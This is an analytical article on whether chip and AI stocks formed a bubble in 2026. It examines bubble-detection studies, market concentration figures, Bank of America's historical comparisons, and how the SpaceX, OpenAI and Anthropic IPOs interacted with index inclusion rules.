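The table would have a second flaw even if it compared chip stocks only with other chip stocks. It takes known bubbles and shows how far prices stood above their averages. An investor in May 2026 needed to know how likely a crash was, given a gap of that size.

Suppose that 60 markets have risen to 50% above their averages and ten of them have then crashed. Five out of six such rises would have ended without a crash, but a table of only the ten crashes would show a gap of 50% every time, and a reader might think the signal infallible. Statisticians call this selection bias, because the choice of cases determines the result in advance.

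When the SOX chip index rose to 33% above its 50-day average this spring, Bespoke's *Documenting the Rally* found three earlier periods when it had been that far above: December 1998, March 2000 and November 2002. Only March 2000 was a major peak. The 1998 reading came before the largest gains of the dotcom boom, and the 2002 reading came about a month after the low that ended the crash. In May, Real Investment Advice wrote that every steep chip rally "in modern memory has ended the same way". That claim is hard to reconcile with these dates unless one treats the 1998 rally and the collapse that began more than a year later as a single episode.

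In March 2024, according to Benzinga, Hartnett described a 25% surge in the stock market over five months as "abnormal" and said such surges normally start from recession lows or mark the onset of bubbles. The SOX's gap was then 36%, already above the average for bubble peaks in his later table. The index stood at 4,605 in early May 2024, touched 3,388 in April 2025 and ended May 2026 at 12,829. An investor who sold in early May 2024 could have bought back at a lower price in April 2025, but one who stayed out until the end of May 2026 would have missed a gain of about 179%.

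One remedy is to choose cases by a rule that does not depend on what happened next. GMO, the investment firm Jeremy Grantham co-founded, calls any price a bubble once it is two standard deviations above its long-term trend after inflation, and it found more than 300 cases across all kinds of assets. In *Valuing AI*, Grantham (2026) wrote that in large developed stock markets these bubbles had always broken and prices had fallen back to the old trend. The exceptions, in other markets, were lasting changes, such as those in the price of oil after 1970 and in the stock markets of developing countries like India.

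That is better evidence for pessimism than a list of famous peaks. But Grantham expects the fall "sooner or later", and because he sets no deadline, a continued rise can't count against his forecast. He also wrote that the US market had already been in bubble territory for a prolonged period.

### What happened to industries that doubled

Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018) set a rule with a time limit in *Bubbles for Fama*. The title refers to Eugene Fama, a Nobel laureate in economics who doubts that anyone can identify bubbles in advance. Fama defines a bubble as an irrational rise in prices that implies a predictable strong decline. If such bubbles exist, returns should on average be poor after very steep price rises.

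The economists divided US companies into 48 industries and looked for every time between 1928 and 2012 when an industry's shares had returned at least 100% over two years, beaten the whole stock market by at least 100 percentage points over the same period, and gained at least 50% over five years. The five-year condition was meant to exclude mere recoveries from a slump. The economists began measuring in the first month an industry met all three conditions.

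They found 40 such run-ups, and 21 were followed by a crash, which they defined as a fall of 40% or more from a peak within the next two years. The chance of a crash in any two-year period, with or without a run-up, was 14%.

The average return nevertheless supported Fama. The 40 industries gained 7% in the following year, 5 points more than the market, but over two years they gained nothing, the same as the market. That average combines the industries that crashed, which lost 42% over two years, with the others, which gained 46%. Health care stocks, for example, doubled in the two years to April 1978 and then rose by more than 65% a year for another three years.

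Even investors who recognized a bubble struggled to profit from it. The 21 industries that crashed took six months on average to peak after meeting the conditions, and they rose by another 30% in that time. Computer hardware stocks met the conditions in March 1999, more than doubled over the next 17 months and then fell by 68%. An investor who bet against them in March 1999 could have run out of money before the fall.

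The chance of a crash increased with the size of the rise:

| Two-year gain, both in total and beyond the market's | US run-ups | Share that crashed | Return relative to the market, one year | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 168 | 20% | +2% | +3% |
| 75% or more | 77 | 36% | +3% | +1% |
| 100% or more | 40 | 53% | +5% | 0% |
| 125% or more | 21 | 76% | −6% | −14% |
| 150% or more | 15 | 80% | −9% | −10% |

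Volatile industries crash more often, but Greenwood and colleagues found that a steep rise in prices increased the risk of a crash even among industries of similar volatility. It did not increase the chance of another boom by as much. In a second dataset from 31 foreign countries, 53 of 107 run-ups ended in a crash, almost the same share as in the United States.

Several of the forty cases belong to the same boom. Automobiles, chemicals, electrical equipment and utilities all appear in 1928 and 1929, and four technology industries appear in 1999 and 2000. The economists allowed for this when they judged how reliable their averages were, but the sample still covers few separate episodes.

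Their list has no entry between October 1980 and October 1992, so no US industry met the conditions in the seven years before the crash of 1987. The Dow's 36% fall would not have counted as a crash by their definition. The 1987 crash is therefore a poor precedent for judging the steep rise in chip stocks in 2026.

### Where the SOX stood on the same scale

Closing prices show roughly where the SOX would have come. YCharts' *PHLX Semiconductor Sector (^SOX)* gives 4,605.35 for 2 May 2024, and Nasdaq's *PHLX Semiconductor* gives 12,829.38 for the end of May 2026:

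12,829.38 / 4,605.35 − 1 = 179%

The S&P 500 rose 48%, from about 5,064 on the same starting date to 7,473.47 on 22 May 2026, the close recorded in Real Investment Advice's *SpaceX IPO*. The SOX gained about 131 percentage points more. It easily met the five-year condition, since it was at around 3,000 in May 2021.

On these figures the SOX passes the 125% threshold, where 76% of past run-ups crashed. But the period is four weeks longer than two years. If it started at the end of May 2024, when the index was roughly a tenth higher, the total gain would be about 150% and the lead over the market not much more than 100 percentage points. The SOX would then pass only the 100% threshold, where 53% of past run-ups crashed.

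The SOX's two-year lead over the S&P 500 probably passed 100 percentage points within weeks of Hartnett's first note. When the SOX closed at 10,514 on 24 April, it had gained 128% in just under two years, but its lead was still below 100 points. Counting from the end of May 2026, a crash by the study's definition would be a fall of at least 40% from a peak by the end of May 2028.

The SOX is not an exact match for the industries in the study. It includes only large companies and limits the weight of the biggest, while the study included every listed US company in an industry and weighted each by its full market value. Nvidia would count for more under the study's method, and its steep rise in 2023 and 2024 might have led the index to meet the study's conditions earlier. The study's closest equivalent to the SOX is electronic equipment, the industry that contained the chip makers. It met the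 conditions in December 1999, rose another 31% in three months and then fell by 75%.

Greenwood and colleagues also compared the run-ups that ended in a crash with those that did not. The industries that crashed had more often risen abruptly, become more volatile and issued many new shares, and their newer companies had more often outperformed the older ones. The rise in chip stocks was abrupt, with the whole two-year gain coming in the second year. According to PortfoliosLab, the SOX lost 7.5% in the year to early May 2025, while the S&P 500 gained 9%.

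In the US data, fast-growing sales did not distinguish industries that crashed from those that did not. This weakens the defense of chip stocks based on chip companies' growth, although sales growth did have some predictive value in the foreign data.

Phillips reported a more hopeful estimate from Denise Chisholm, a strategist at the fund manager Fidelity, who calculated that chip stocks had historically had a 70% chance of beating the market over the next 12 months. In the study's list, 22 of the 40 industries (55%) beat the market in the year after they met the conditions. Neither figure rules out a crash soon afterwards, and seven of those 22 industries went on to crash within the study's period.

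### Tests for explosive prices

Economists also test for bubbles by looking at the pattern of price changes. Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu published the standard method in 2015, and some central banks use it to monitor markets. It assumes that someone who knowingly pays too much for a share must expect to sell it for even more. The gap between the share's price and what it is worth therefore has to keep growing, or nobody would hold the share.

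In its simplest form, the test estimates δ in this equation:

price today = constant + δ × price yesterday + random change

If δ equals 1, the price follows a random walk, so its past level does not affect the next expected change. If δ is below 1, the price tends to return to some normal level. If δ is above 1, the price is explosive, meaning that it tends to rise more the higher it gets. Researchers usually run the test on the logarithm of the price, or on the ratio of price to dividends, so that ordinary compound growth does not produce a positive result.

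Bubbles start and stop, so one estimate for the whole period could miss them. For each date, the method tests many periods that end on that date but start at different times, and keeps the strongest evidence that δ exceeds 1. It dates an explosive period from when this evidence rises above a critical value until it falls back below that value.

A new technology can mislead this test badly, according to Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*. In their model, a technology such as electricity or AI raises the growth of dividends for some years, first by more and more and then by less and less. Investors can see this coming, so the share price includes a term for the extra growth still ahead:

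T(t) = g(t+1) + ρ g(t+2) + ρ² g(t+3) + …

Here g is the extra dividend growth in each future period and ρ is a discount factor, about 0.97 a year for US stocks. Until the extra growth begins, T increases by a factor of 1/ρ each period because that growth is getting closer. A bubble in the same model grows at the same rate, so the test cannot distinguish the two from prices alone.

Chen and colleagues simulated markets that contained a new technology but no bubble. A bubble test designed to give a false alarm 5% of the time gave one in 93% of the simulations when they used prices, and in every simulation when they used the ratio of price to dividends. They then corrected for technology by estimating how prices before the boom had moved with productivity, spending on computers and software, and patents, and ran the test on the part of the price that these factors could not explain.

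The uncorrected test found two explosive periods in the Nasdaq during the dotcom years, a short one in May 1996 and a longer one from November 1999 to March 2000. After the correction, only December 1999 to March 2000 remained. The corrected test found no explosive period in the index during the AI rally of 2020 to 2025, but two of the seven largest technology companies, Tesla and Apple, still showed signs of one.

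The result for the AI years is weaker than the one for 2000. A stock boom can cause companies to buy more computers and file more patents, and the correction then attributes part of the bubble to technology. Chen and colleagues so interpret the absence of a signal as a limit on how large a bubble could be, not as proof that there was none. The links they estimated between technology and prices also changed over time in both periods, which makes the correction less dependable.

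The standard test also copes badly with changes in volatility, so a burst of large price swings can look like explosive growth. In *Is There an AI Bubble?*, Sarkar and Wells (2026) used a version that allows volatility to change and has separate cut-offs for the start and end of a bubble. They applied it to 12 companies, including the chip makers Nvidia, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC, concentrating on the years since 2020.

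They found explosive prices at many of the companies, but at different times. Tesla's explosive period ran from June 2020 to March 2021, and Nvidia's from January to August 2024. In the current cycle the evidence was strongest for Alphabet and TSMC. An older test, which assumes constant volatility, classified prices as explosive at more of the companies.

An explosive period can end without a crash. Sarkar and Wells date the end of Nvidia's to August 2024, but its shares reached $147 that November, and the company was worth far more by May 2026. The tests also give different start dates for the dot-com bubble, the one bubble that almost everyone accepts. Sarkar and Wells date its start in the Nasdaq to April 1995, while Chen and colleagues' corrected test gives December 1999. An investor who sold on the first date would have missed nearly five years of gains.

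*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* points out that even a clear signal would show only that prices had grown explosively and could not prove that investors were irrational. Both new studies focus on prices up to 2025, before the SOX rose 70% in the spring of 2026.

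## How much of the market the AI companies make up

Hartnett calculated the 48% in his 22 May note by adding SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic to a group that Bank of America calls the AI Big 10. According to Jackson, only four of the ten are chip companies: Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD and Micron. The other six are Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Apple and Tesla. Apple earns most of its money from phones, and Tesla from cars.

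### Ways of measuring concentration

The usual method is to divide the combined market value of a group of companies by the value of the whole market. The result depends heavily on which companies are included. In late May the technology sector made up more than 44% of the S&P 500, according to Ranasinghe, while the Miami Herald put the nine largest companies at 37.7%. The sector contains dozens of companies but leaves out four of the AI Big 10, because index providers classify Alphabet and Meta under communication services, and Amazon and Tesla under consumer goods and services.

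A group's share also hides how evenly its members divide it. Kritzman and Turkington (2025), in *The Fallacy of Concentration*, therefore use the "effective number" of stocks:

effective number = 1 / (w₁² + w₂² + … + w_N²)

Each w is one company's share of the index. If 500 companies are all the same size, the effective number is 500. Suppose ten companies make up 40% of the index and the other 490 split the rest equally. If the ten are the same size, the effective number is 60. If one of the ten makes up 22% and the other nine make up 2% each, the effective number is 19, although the group's share is still 40%.

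By this measure, the S&P 500 in May 2025 was close to its most concentrated in 27 years. Kritzman and Turkington attributed this to some sectors growing relative to others and a few companies growing within their sectors.

### The bank's list of past peaks

Goelzer's *Weekly Market Update* (2026), a newsletter from an investment manager, gives the figures behind the bank's historical chart.

| Period | Group | Share at the peak |
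|---|---|---|
| Late 1800s | Railroads | 63% |
| 1920s | Utilities and industrial companies | 36% |
| Early 1970s | The Nifty Fifty, about 50 large growth companies | 40% |
| Late 1980s | Japanese stocks | 44% |
| Late 1990s | Technology, media and telecom companies | 41% |
| June 2026 | AI Big 10 | 39% (not necessarily a peak) |

These groups, which include a single industry, a list of 50 popular stocks, a country and three sectors, have little in common except their size. Ten companies in 2026 made up about as much of the market as 50 had in the early 1970s, so the market was more concentrated in 2026 even though the percentages are similar.

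The comparison with the late 1990s has the opposite bias and understates today's share. The 41% covers every technology, media and telecom company, so the closest 2026 figure is the technology sector's share, which is more than 44% even without Alphabet and Meta. By that measure, the US market was already more concentrated in technology than at the dotcom peak before any of the three new companies listed.

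The market was much less concentrated in its largest companies during the dotcom boom. Morningstar's *Stock Market Concentration Has Surpassed Its 1930s Peak* (2026) uses a century of US stock records from the Center for Research in Security Prices (CRSP). In that boom, the ten largest companies passed 20% of the market only in the late 1990s. They reached 37.7% in October 2025, just above the previous record of 37.3%, set in May 1932.

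According to Finaeon's *Is Market Concentration an Anomaly?* (2026), the Bank of the United States and other financial companies made up over 90% of US market value between 1790 and 1840. The railroads were therefore not the only greater concentration on record, contrary to what Jackson said. Bank of America's chart draws on Finaeon's data. It is reasonable to leave out a market that consisted of little more than banks and insurers, but the 63% is not the historical maximum.

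### What the shares are shares of

Reports disagree about which market the shares are measured against. In the chart note that Jackson reproduced, Japan's figure is a share of the MSCI ACWI, an index of stocks from around the world, and the others are shares of the US stock market. Goelzer's version has the same note on Japan but gives the S&P 500 for the rest. The older figures cannot be shares of the S&P 500, because it has existed in its present form only since 1957. The AI Big 10 figure probably is, since both Jackson and Goelzer describe the group's size that way.

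Measuring against the whole US market instead of the S&P 500 lowers the share by several percentage points. PWL Capital's *The US Stock Market is Concentrated. So What?* (2026) found that the ten largest holdings made up 34% of a fund that owns nearly 3,500 US stocks. A month later, *Is the S&P 500 still diversified?* (Greenberg, 2026) put the ten largest stocks at a record 43% of the S&P 500. If the AI Big 10's share shrank in the same proportion, 39% of the S&P 500 would be about 31% of the whole US market, below every earlier peak on the bank's list.

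That estimate is probably too low. The two figures are a month apart, and CRSP's 37.7% suggests that measuring against the whole market lowers the share by less than this. But if the bank measured the railroads and the 1920s against all US stocks and the AI companies against the S&P 500, the comparison overstates how extreme 2026 was relative to the older episodes.

Japan's 44% counts every Japanese company in the index, from carmakers to banks. The equivalent figure for 2026 is the United States' share of world stocks, which Dimson, Marsh and Staunton (2026) put at about 62% in *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026*. The AI Big 10 alone made up less than a quarter of world stocks (39% of 62% is 24%, and the S&P 500 is only part of the US market). Concentration in 2026 was therefore far higher than Japan's in the 1980s if one compares the two countries, but roughly half as high if one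 compares the AI Big 10 with all Japanese companies.

### When railroads made up 63% of the market

Jackson dates the 63% railroad figure to the 1880s, while Goelzer says only the late 1800s. Dimson and his co-authors, who have compiled market data going back to 1900, give the same figure for the start of that year.

Railroads dominated the market for so long that either date is possible. ETFGI's *Visualizing 200 Years of U.S. Stock Market Sectors* puts them at more than 60% of US market value during the construction boom that followed the Civil War. Global Financial Data's *200 Years of the United States Stock Market in One Graph* puts them at over half from the Civil War until 1900, but it also says that other sectors began to displace transport companies in the 1880s. If the railroads' share was already shrinking then, it is unlikely to have been 63% in both the 1880s and 1900. The bank's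 figure may well be the 1900 figure with the wrong decade attached.

Jackson wrote that the railroad era ended with the bust of the 1890s, a period of overbuilding and bond defaults. But if railroads still made up 63% of the market in 1900, they dominated it even after that bust.

The railroads' share of the market has since fallen to less than 1%, but Dimson and colleagues found that railroad stocks have outperformed both the US market and their newer technology competitors since 1900. An industry's share can shrink while its investors do well, because new companies list, existing ones issue shares, and money paid out as dividends no longer counts towards market value. The railroads, the largest concentration on the bank's list, therefore don't support the idea that investors in a dominant industry must do badly afterwards.

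### Whether three new companies could lift the share to 48%

Hartnett wrote that with the new companies added, concentration "easily surpasses" every peak on the bank's list except the railroads. The arithmetic is easy to repeat. ByteTree valued the S&P 500 at about $65 trillion around the start of June. The Miami Herald story gave expected values of $1.75 trillion for SpaceX and nearly $1 trillion for OpenAI. Assuming another $1 trillion for Anthropic brings the total to about $3.75 trillion, a high estimate given that the same story put the three companies' combined value at close to $3 trillion.

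The new companies enlarge the market as well as the group, so their value goes on both the top and the bottom of the fraction:

new share = (starting share × 65 + 3.75) / (65 + 3.75)

Munene's *SpaceX and OpenAI IPO Plans Revive Wall Street Fears Over AI Bubble* gave the starting share as about 40%, while other reports mention 44%. By 1 July the bank's own figure for the AI Big 10 was 41% of the S&P, according to *AI泡沫警报！十大巨头占标普41%* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 中财网.

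| Starting share of the S&P 500 | Group | Share with the three companies added |
|---|---|---|
| 39% | AI Big 10 in late June | 42% |
| 40% | AI Big 10 in late May | 43% |
| 41% | AI Big 10 on 1 July | 44% |
| 44% | Technology sector in late May | 47% |

Only the technology sector's share leads to the 47–48% that Jackson reported. The AI Big 10 could have made up at most about 42% of the index in late May, because the nine biggest companies then made up 37.7%, an average of 4.2% each, and a tenth could be no bigger than that average. If the nine were the AI Big 10 without AMD, adding AMD's 1.3% gives 39%, the figure Goelzer published a month later.

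The bank's starting point for the AI Big 10 must therefore have been around 40%. The rise from there to 48% is too big, because it would require the three new companies to be worth about $10 trillion. The television commentator Jim Cramer warned that a shortage of shares could drive SpaceX alone to $5 trillion, but that would raise the share only to 46%.

Hartnett's calculation is not public, so any explanation of the difference is a guess. He may have started from the technology sector's 44%, which fits the result best but contradicts the description of the group. Forgetting to enlarge the market would also add a few points, taking a starting share of 40% to 46%.

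At 43%, the enlarged group would still exceed the bank's figures for the 1920s, the Nifty Fifty and the dotcom boom, though the dotcom peak by only two points. It would fall just short of Japan's 44%. The word "easily" therefore depends on the 48% figure.

### Why it might matter

People who buy an S&P 500 fund usually want to spread their money across the US economy, but ten companies make up 40% of the fund. A 30% fall in those ten would take 12% off its value even if the other 490 didn't change, and a rise in the ten would lift it in the same way. Fortune (2026) reported in May that strategists at Goldman Sachs, led by Ben Snider, had called the index "one big trade". Technology had produced 85% of its 10% return for the year so far. All other sectors together had contributed 1.5 percentage points, less than Nvidia alone.

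Ranasinghe pointed out that an index so dominated by technology can hide weakness in the consumer and financial companies that depend more directly on the economy. An investor who looked only at the S&P 500's record highs in May could easily have missed that weakness.

Some investors also face limits on how much they can hold in very large companies. Under US law, a fund can call itself diversified only if the holdings that each exceed 5% of its assets add up to no more than 25%. Nvidia made up 9% of the S&P 500 in May, and Apple about 7% at the start of June. An index fund that held both at full weight would exceed the limit with two more holdings above 5%. Morningstar notes that many funds have had to register as "nondiversified" for this reason. Other investors have internal risk limits that keep them from holding the biggest companies at full weight, so they fall behind the index whenever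 those companies do well.

The ten companies also depend on the same spending. Much of what Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta pay for data centers becomes revenue for Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD and Micron. If the buyers decided that AI was not earning enough, the sellers would lose orders, and the share prices of both groups would probably fall. Owning all ten reduces the risk from one badly run company, but it offers little protection if AI disappoints investors generally.

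Axios' *AI concentration is everywhere* (2026) described this dependence outside the stock market too. It cited an estimate by the Harvard economist Jason Furman that AI investment drove over 90% of US economic growth in the first half of 2025. Falling share prices could lead executives to cut that investment, which would slow the economy. Axios also reported a warning from the rating agency Moody's that losses on AI could spread through private credit (loans made by investment funds instead of banks).

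Bianco (2026) found in *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets* that the six-month correlation between AI-related companies and the others had become slightly negative by October. When one half of the index fell, the other tended to rise a little, so an index fund still offered real diversification. That diversification may fail in a crash, because frightened or indebted owners often sell whatever they can.

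### Whether concentration predicts lower returns

The S&P 500 has returned more than average when its concentration was increasing and less than average when concentration was decreasing, according to a study by Michael Mauboussin and Dan Callahan of Morgan Stanley cited in Carlson (2026), *It's a Concentrated World*. Finaeon found much the same over two centuries.

Mauboussin and Callahan's result is good news only if concentration keeps rising. When the largest companies' shares rise fastest, they raise both the index and its concentration, so the two go together almost automatically. An investor in May 2026 could see that concentration had risen but could not know whether it would keep rising.

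The 1932 record does not fit the usual pattern, because it came after most of the crash had already happened. The ten largest companies' share of the market reached 37.3% in May of that year, presumably because smaller companies had fallen further. The Dow reached its low about six weeks later, so anyone who treated record concentration as a reason to sell would have sold close to the bottom.

Kritzman and Turkington tested whether an investor could have gained by acting on concentration in advance. They measured concentration across 49 industries in data going back to 1926. Each month, their simulated investor calculated the percentile rank of the current effective number among its past values and put that percentage of the portfolio into stocks. If the market was more evenly spread than in 30% of earlier months, for example, 30% went into stocks and the rest into cash.

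| | Concentration rule | Constant holding |
|---|---|---|
| Average share in stocks | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| Annual return above cash | 4.7% | 5.6% |
| Volatility | 12.1% | 10.7% |

The rule earned less and was riskier than holding a constant amount, which left the investor with more than twice as much money. In a separate test, Kritzman and Turkington measured concentration within ten sectors at the end of each year from 1998 to 2023. Concentration explained less than half of one percent of the differences in the next year's returns, volatility or largest fall.

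They offer three reasons. Large companies sell many products in many countries, which protects them from local trouble, and successful companies grow to make up more of the market. They also consider the US stock market highly efficient, meaning that prices already reflect what investors know. To check whether size brings risk, they compared the S&P 500's eight largest stocks, on average, with the 328 smallest, which had the same combined value. Annualized volatility, measured monthly, was 18.5% for the large stocks and 19.1% for the small ones.

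The same data show volatility of only about 16% for the groups in between, so the largest companies were less volatile than the smallest in the index but not less volatile than the mid-sized ones. The figures are also averages since 1998, which include years when the largest companies had less in common than the AI Big 10. The study, which the *Financial Analysts Journal* published in April 2026, is good evidence against selling because of concentration alone, but weaker evidence that a market dependent on one technology is safe.

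The ten largest US stocks passed their dotcom-era share of the market in late 2020, and Morningstar notes that anyone who left the market then would have missed several years of exceptional gains. Many other national markets are even more concentrated in their ten largest companies than the US market is, according to Carlson.

Skeptics have another argument, which does not depend on past crashes. A blog post from the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, calculated that if each of the ten largest stocks repeated its return of the past decade, together they would make up 73% of the market value of the 500 largest companies. Growth at that pace has to slow at some point, but it could slow without the stocks falling, and the calculation does not show when the slowdown will happen. Elm Wealth's *Concentrating on Concentration* accepts that acting on concentration tends to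 hurt investors and argues that they should worry instead about the very low returns Elm Wealth expects from US stocks as a whole.

The strongest defense of the AI companies' size is that they also earn a large share of profits. This defense depends on how the two shares compare. If a group makes up 40% of the market's value and earns 40% of its profits, investors pay the same price for each dollar of the group's profits as they pay elsewhere. If it earns only 30% of the profits, they pay 56% more per dollar than for the rest of the market, which is justified only if the group's profits grow faster. The defense works less well for the three new companies, since SpaceX lost nearly $5 billion in the year before its listing and would add far more to the group's value than to its profits.

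### The share since May

Concentration rose into the summer and then declined. The AI Big 10 made up 41% of the market on 1 July, matching the bank's figure for the dotcom peak without new listings adding to the total. The most recent figure, from late November, covers the ten largest stocks and comes from *Barron's Streetwise*, 24/7 Wall St.'s summary of a financial podcast.

| Date in 2026 | Group | Share of the S&P 500 | Reported by |
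|---|---|---|---|
| 22 June | AI Big 10 | 39% | Goelzer |
| 1 July | AI Big 10 | 41% | 中财网 |
| 16 July | Ten largest stocks | 43% | Greenberg |
| 6 September | Ten largest stocks | Almost 40% | Carlson |
| 11 October | 41 AI-related companies | 48.7% | Bianco |
| 26 November | Ten largest stocks | 37% | 24/7 Wall St. |

Bianco's October figure is almost the same as Hartnett's 48%, but he reached it by redrawing Hartnett's chart with a broader group of 41 companies, including eight utilities and four makers of capital equipment. The broader group is arguably better for comparison with the late 1990s, for which the bank counted three whole sectors.

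The AI Big 10 made up at most about 37% of the S&P 500 in late November, because that was the share of the ten largest companies. The maximum could be slightly higher if the podcast counted Alphabet's two classes of shares as separate stocks. The AI Big 10's share was at least four points lower than on 1 July, and the 37% maximum is close to the 36% the bank gives for the 1920s.

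## The SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic share sales

Hartnett's second note in May 2026 opened with SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose shares the public could not yet buy. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, had absorbed his AI company xAI in February. OpenAI develops the chatbot ChatGPT, and Anthropic develops Claude. By early December, SpaceX and Anthropic had carried out the two largest IPOs in history, but OpenAI had not yet gone public.

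### How a very large IPO can affect other shares

Some investors buy new shares with spare cash, but others sell shares they already own to raise the money. Those sales can push down other share prices, probably especially those of similar companies.

Index funds buy a little later, once a company joins the index they copy. They have to buy its shares whatever the price. They have no spare cash, so they raise the money by selling a little of everything else they own.

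Employees and early investors usually agree not to sell their shares for some months after an IPO, most often 180 days in the United States. When this lock-up ends, many more shares can come onto the market than the company sold in the IPO.

SpaceX planned to raise $75 billion. *What SpaceX's IPO Tells Us About the AI Bubble* (Kaul, 2026) reports that all US IPOs together raised $70.1 billion in 2025. But the S&P 500 was worth about $65 trillion, so the planned sale equaled little more than 0.1% of the index's value.

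Companies also buy back their own shares, which returns money to investors. In a Bloomberg column that Advisor Perspectives republished in June, Chris Hughes cited Goldman Sachs forecasts of $1.1 trillion in new shares and $1.3 trillion in buybacks during 2026. On those figures, investors as a group would have $200 billion left after paying for the IPOs. Goldman expected 2027 to be harder because lock-ups would be ending.

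Strategists at Deutsche Bank, whom Hughes also cited, estimated that the largest IPOs could on their own lower the US market by about 1%. That would take about $650 billion off the S&P 500, more than three times the roughly $195 billion that Kaul expected the three AI companies to raise. This implies that share values would fall by much more than the money investors take out. But the market often moves by 1% in a day, so an effect of that size would be very hard to detect afterwards.

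### How much of SpaceX index funds had to buy

SpaceX confirmed on 11 June that it was selling 555,555,555 shares at $135 each (*Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering*, 2026). The banks running the sale could buy another 83,333,333 within 30 days, which would bring the total to $86 billion. At that price the whole company was worth about $1.77 trillion (Fortune, 2026), so investors were buying only about 4% of it.

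A company's float is the part of its shares that the public can trade. Musk, employees and early investors kept nearly all of SpaceX's shares outside the float. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Musk would have about 82.4% of the votes after the IPO, mostly through a class of unlisted shares that carry ten votes each.

Most index providers weight a company by the value of its float. S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026), which runs the S&P 500, calculated the weights that companies of different sizes would have had in the index at the end of March. A float of $50 billion would have made up 0.089% of the index and a float of $100 billion 0.179%, so SpaceX's $75 billion float would have made up about 0.13%. A float of $1.75 trillion would have made up 3.04%. Someone with $1,000 in an S&P 500 fund would therefore hold about $1.30 of SpaceX if its float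 were $75 billion and about $30 if it were $1.75 trillion.

The Nasdaq-100, which holds 100 of the largest non-financial companies on the Nasdaq exchange, has its own formula. Nasdaq (2026) has used this one since 1 May:

value counted = share price × listed shares, or share price × 3 × float shares if that is less

At the IPO price, Nasdaq would have counted SpaceX at 3 × $75 billion, or $225 billion. By the time the company joined in July, the figure was about $300 billion, according to Quartz (2026), and J.P. Morgan put the weight at roughly 1.3%. That fits a share price of about $156 if the banks had bought all their extra shares by then.

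In an example, Nasdaq (2026) assumed that funds tracking the index hold $600 billion. If SpaceX had a 1.3% weight in the index, those funds would have had to buy $7.8 billion of its shares, about 8% of the float and less than half a percent of the company.

| Index and method | Value of SpaceX counted | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500, if every share counted | $1,750 billion | 3.04% |
| Nasdaq-100 in July, three times float | About $300 billion | About 1.3% |
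| S&P 500, float only | $75 billion | 0.13% |
| S&P Total Market Index, float only | $75 billion | 0.12% |
| S&P 500 in practice | Nothing, because SpaceX was not eligible | 0% |

Hartnett appears to have calculated his 48% figure using the three companies' full market value, so it is a poor guide to how much index funds would have to buy.

### Who changed the rules, and who did not

To join the S&P 500, a company must have traded for at least 12 months and have a float of at least 10%. It must also have made a profit in its latest quarter and over its latest four quarters combined. On 30 April S&P proposed cutting the wait to six months and exempting very large companies from the float and profit tests. S&P said it had been watching for IPOs by companies of unprecedented size, almost certainly meaning SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic.

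On 4 June, eight days before SpaceX began trading, S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) abandoned all three changes to the S&P 500, saying that size alone should not earn a company an exception. But it loosened the rules for broader indexes such as its Total Market Index. A company with a float below 10% can now join those if the float is worth at least a tenth as much as the hundredth-largest US company. That company was worth $112 billion at the end of 2025, so the threshold is about $11 billion, which SpaceX easily cleared.

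SpaceX therefore can't join the S&P 500 by the normal route before June 2027, and it may have to wait longer. Bloomberg's *SpaceX and Other Mega IPOs May Wait Years* (2026) reported that analysts at Evercore ISI, an investment bank, did not expect SpaceX to make an annual profit until 2027.

Nasdaq, by contrast, relaxed its entry rules for large new companies. Until the end of April, a new company normally had to trade for three full calendar months and have a float of at least 10%. Since 1 May, a company whose total value would rank among the index's 40 largest can join after 15 trading days, however small its float. Nasdaq (2026) had proposed this "fast entry" in February, arguing that large new companies often took too long to join.

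The February version would have counted companies with a small float at five times that float. *IPOs* (2026), a post on TheCorporateCounsel.net, reported that this drew criticism. A company worth $1 trillion with a float of 5% would have been counted at $250 billion, although the public could trade only $50 billion of its shares. Nasdaq then reduced the multiple to three, which would count the same company at $150 billion.

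Nasdaq argues that its new cap is stricter than the old rule, under which a company with a float of exactly 10% counted at its full market value, ten times its float. This is true for companies that would have qualified under the old rules. SpaceX probably would not have, because its float was too small, and the new rules were much more generous to it. Kaul mentioned a suggestion that the rules were being relaxed to get index funds to buy SpaceX. Nasdaq also had a commercial interest, since it runs the exchange on which SpaceX chose to list.

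Invesco (2026), a fund manager, compared how five US indexes treated very large IPOs in June.

| Index | Earliest entry | Minimum float | Weight based on |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | After 12 months, if profitable | 10% | Float |
| Nasdaq-100 | About 15 trading days | None | Up to three times float |
| Russell 1000 | About 5 trading days | 5%, or less if expiring lock-ups should lift it above 5% within a year | Float |
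| MSCI USA | About 10 trading days | Set by value, not percentage | Float |
| CRSP US Total Market | About 5 trading days | 10%, or a float worth at least 0.005% of the market | Float |

Russell's fast entry was also new. It took effect on 26 May, less than three weeks before SpaceX listed.

### What the ten largest IPOs can show

Hartnett's team looked at how markets behaved around the ten largest IPOs until then and found no consistent pattern. According to *BofA's Hartnett sees sell signal for risk assets*, the listings of Alibaba, the online retailer, and ICBC, China's largest bank, were "rocket fuel" for Chinese stocks in the following months. Broad indexes were materially lower nine to twelve months after the listings of Visa and the Asian insurer AIA.

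The two declines are hard to blame on the IPOs. Visa sold its shares in March 2008, the same week the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed, and US stocks then fell because of a banking crisis that was already under way. AIA listed in Hong Kong in October 2010, before the worst of the euro debt crisis. Its owner, the American insurer AIG, was selling to repay a government rescue, so the sale doesn't show whether AIG thought prices were high.

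In both successes, steep falls followed the gains. The Shanghai Composite, the main index of mainland Chinese shares, roughly tripled in the year after ICBC's listing in October 2006 and then lost about 70%. It more than doubled in the nine months after Alibaba's listing in September 2014 and then fell by over 40% in less than three months. Investors who took these listings as a good sign would have had to sell before the falls to keep most of their gains. Alibaba listed in New York, so its IPO is unlikely to have caused the boom in Shanghai.

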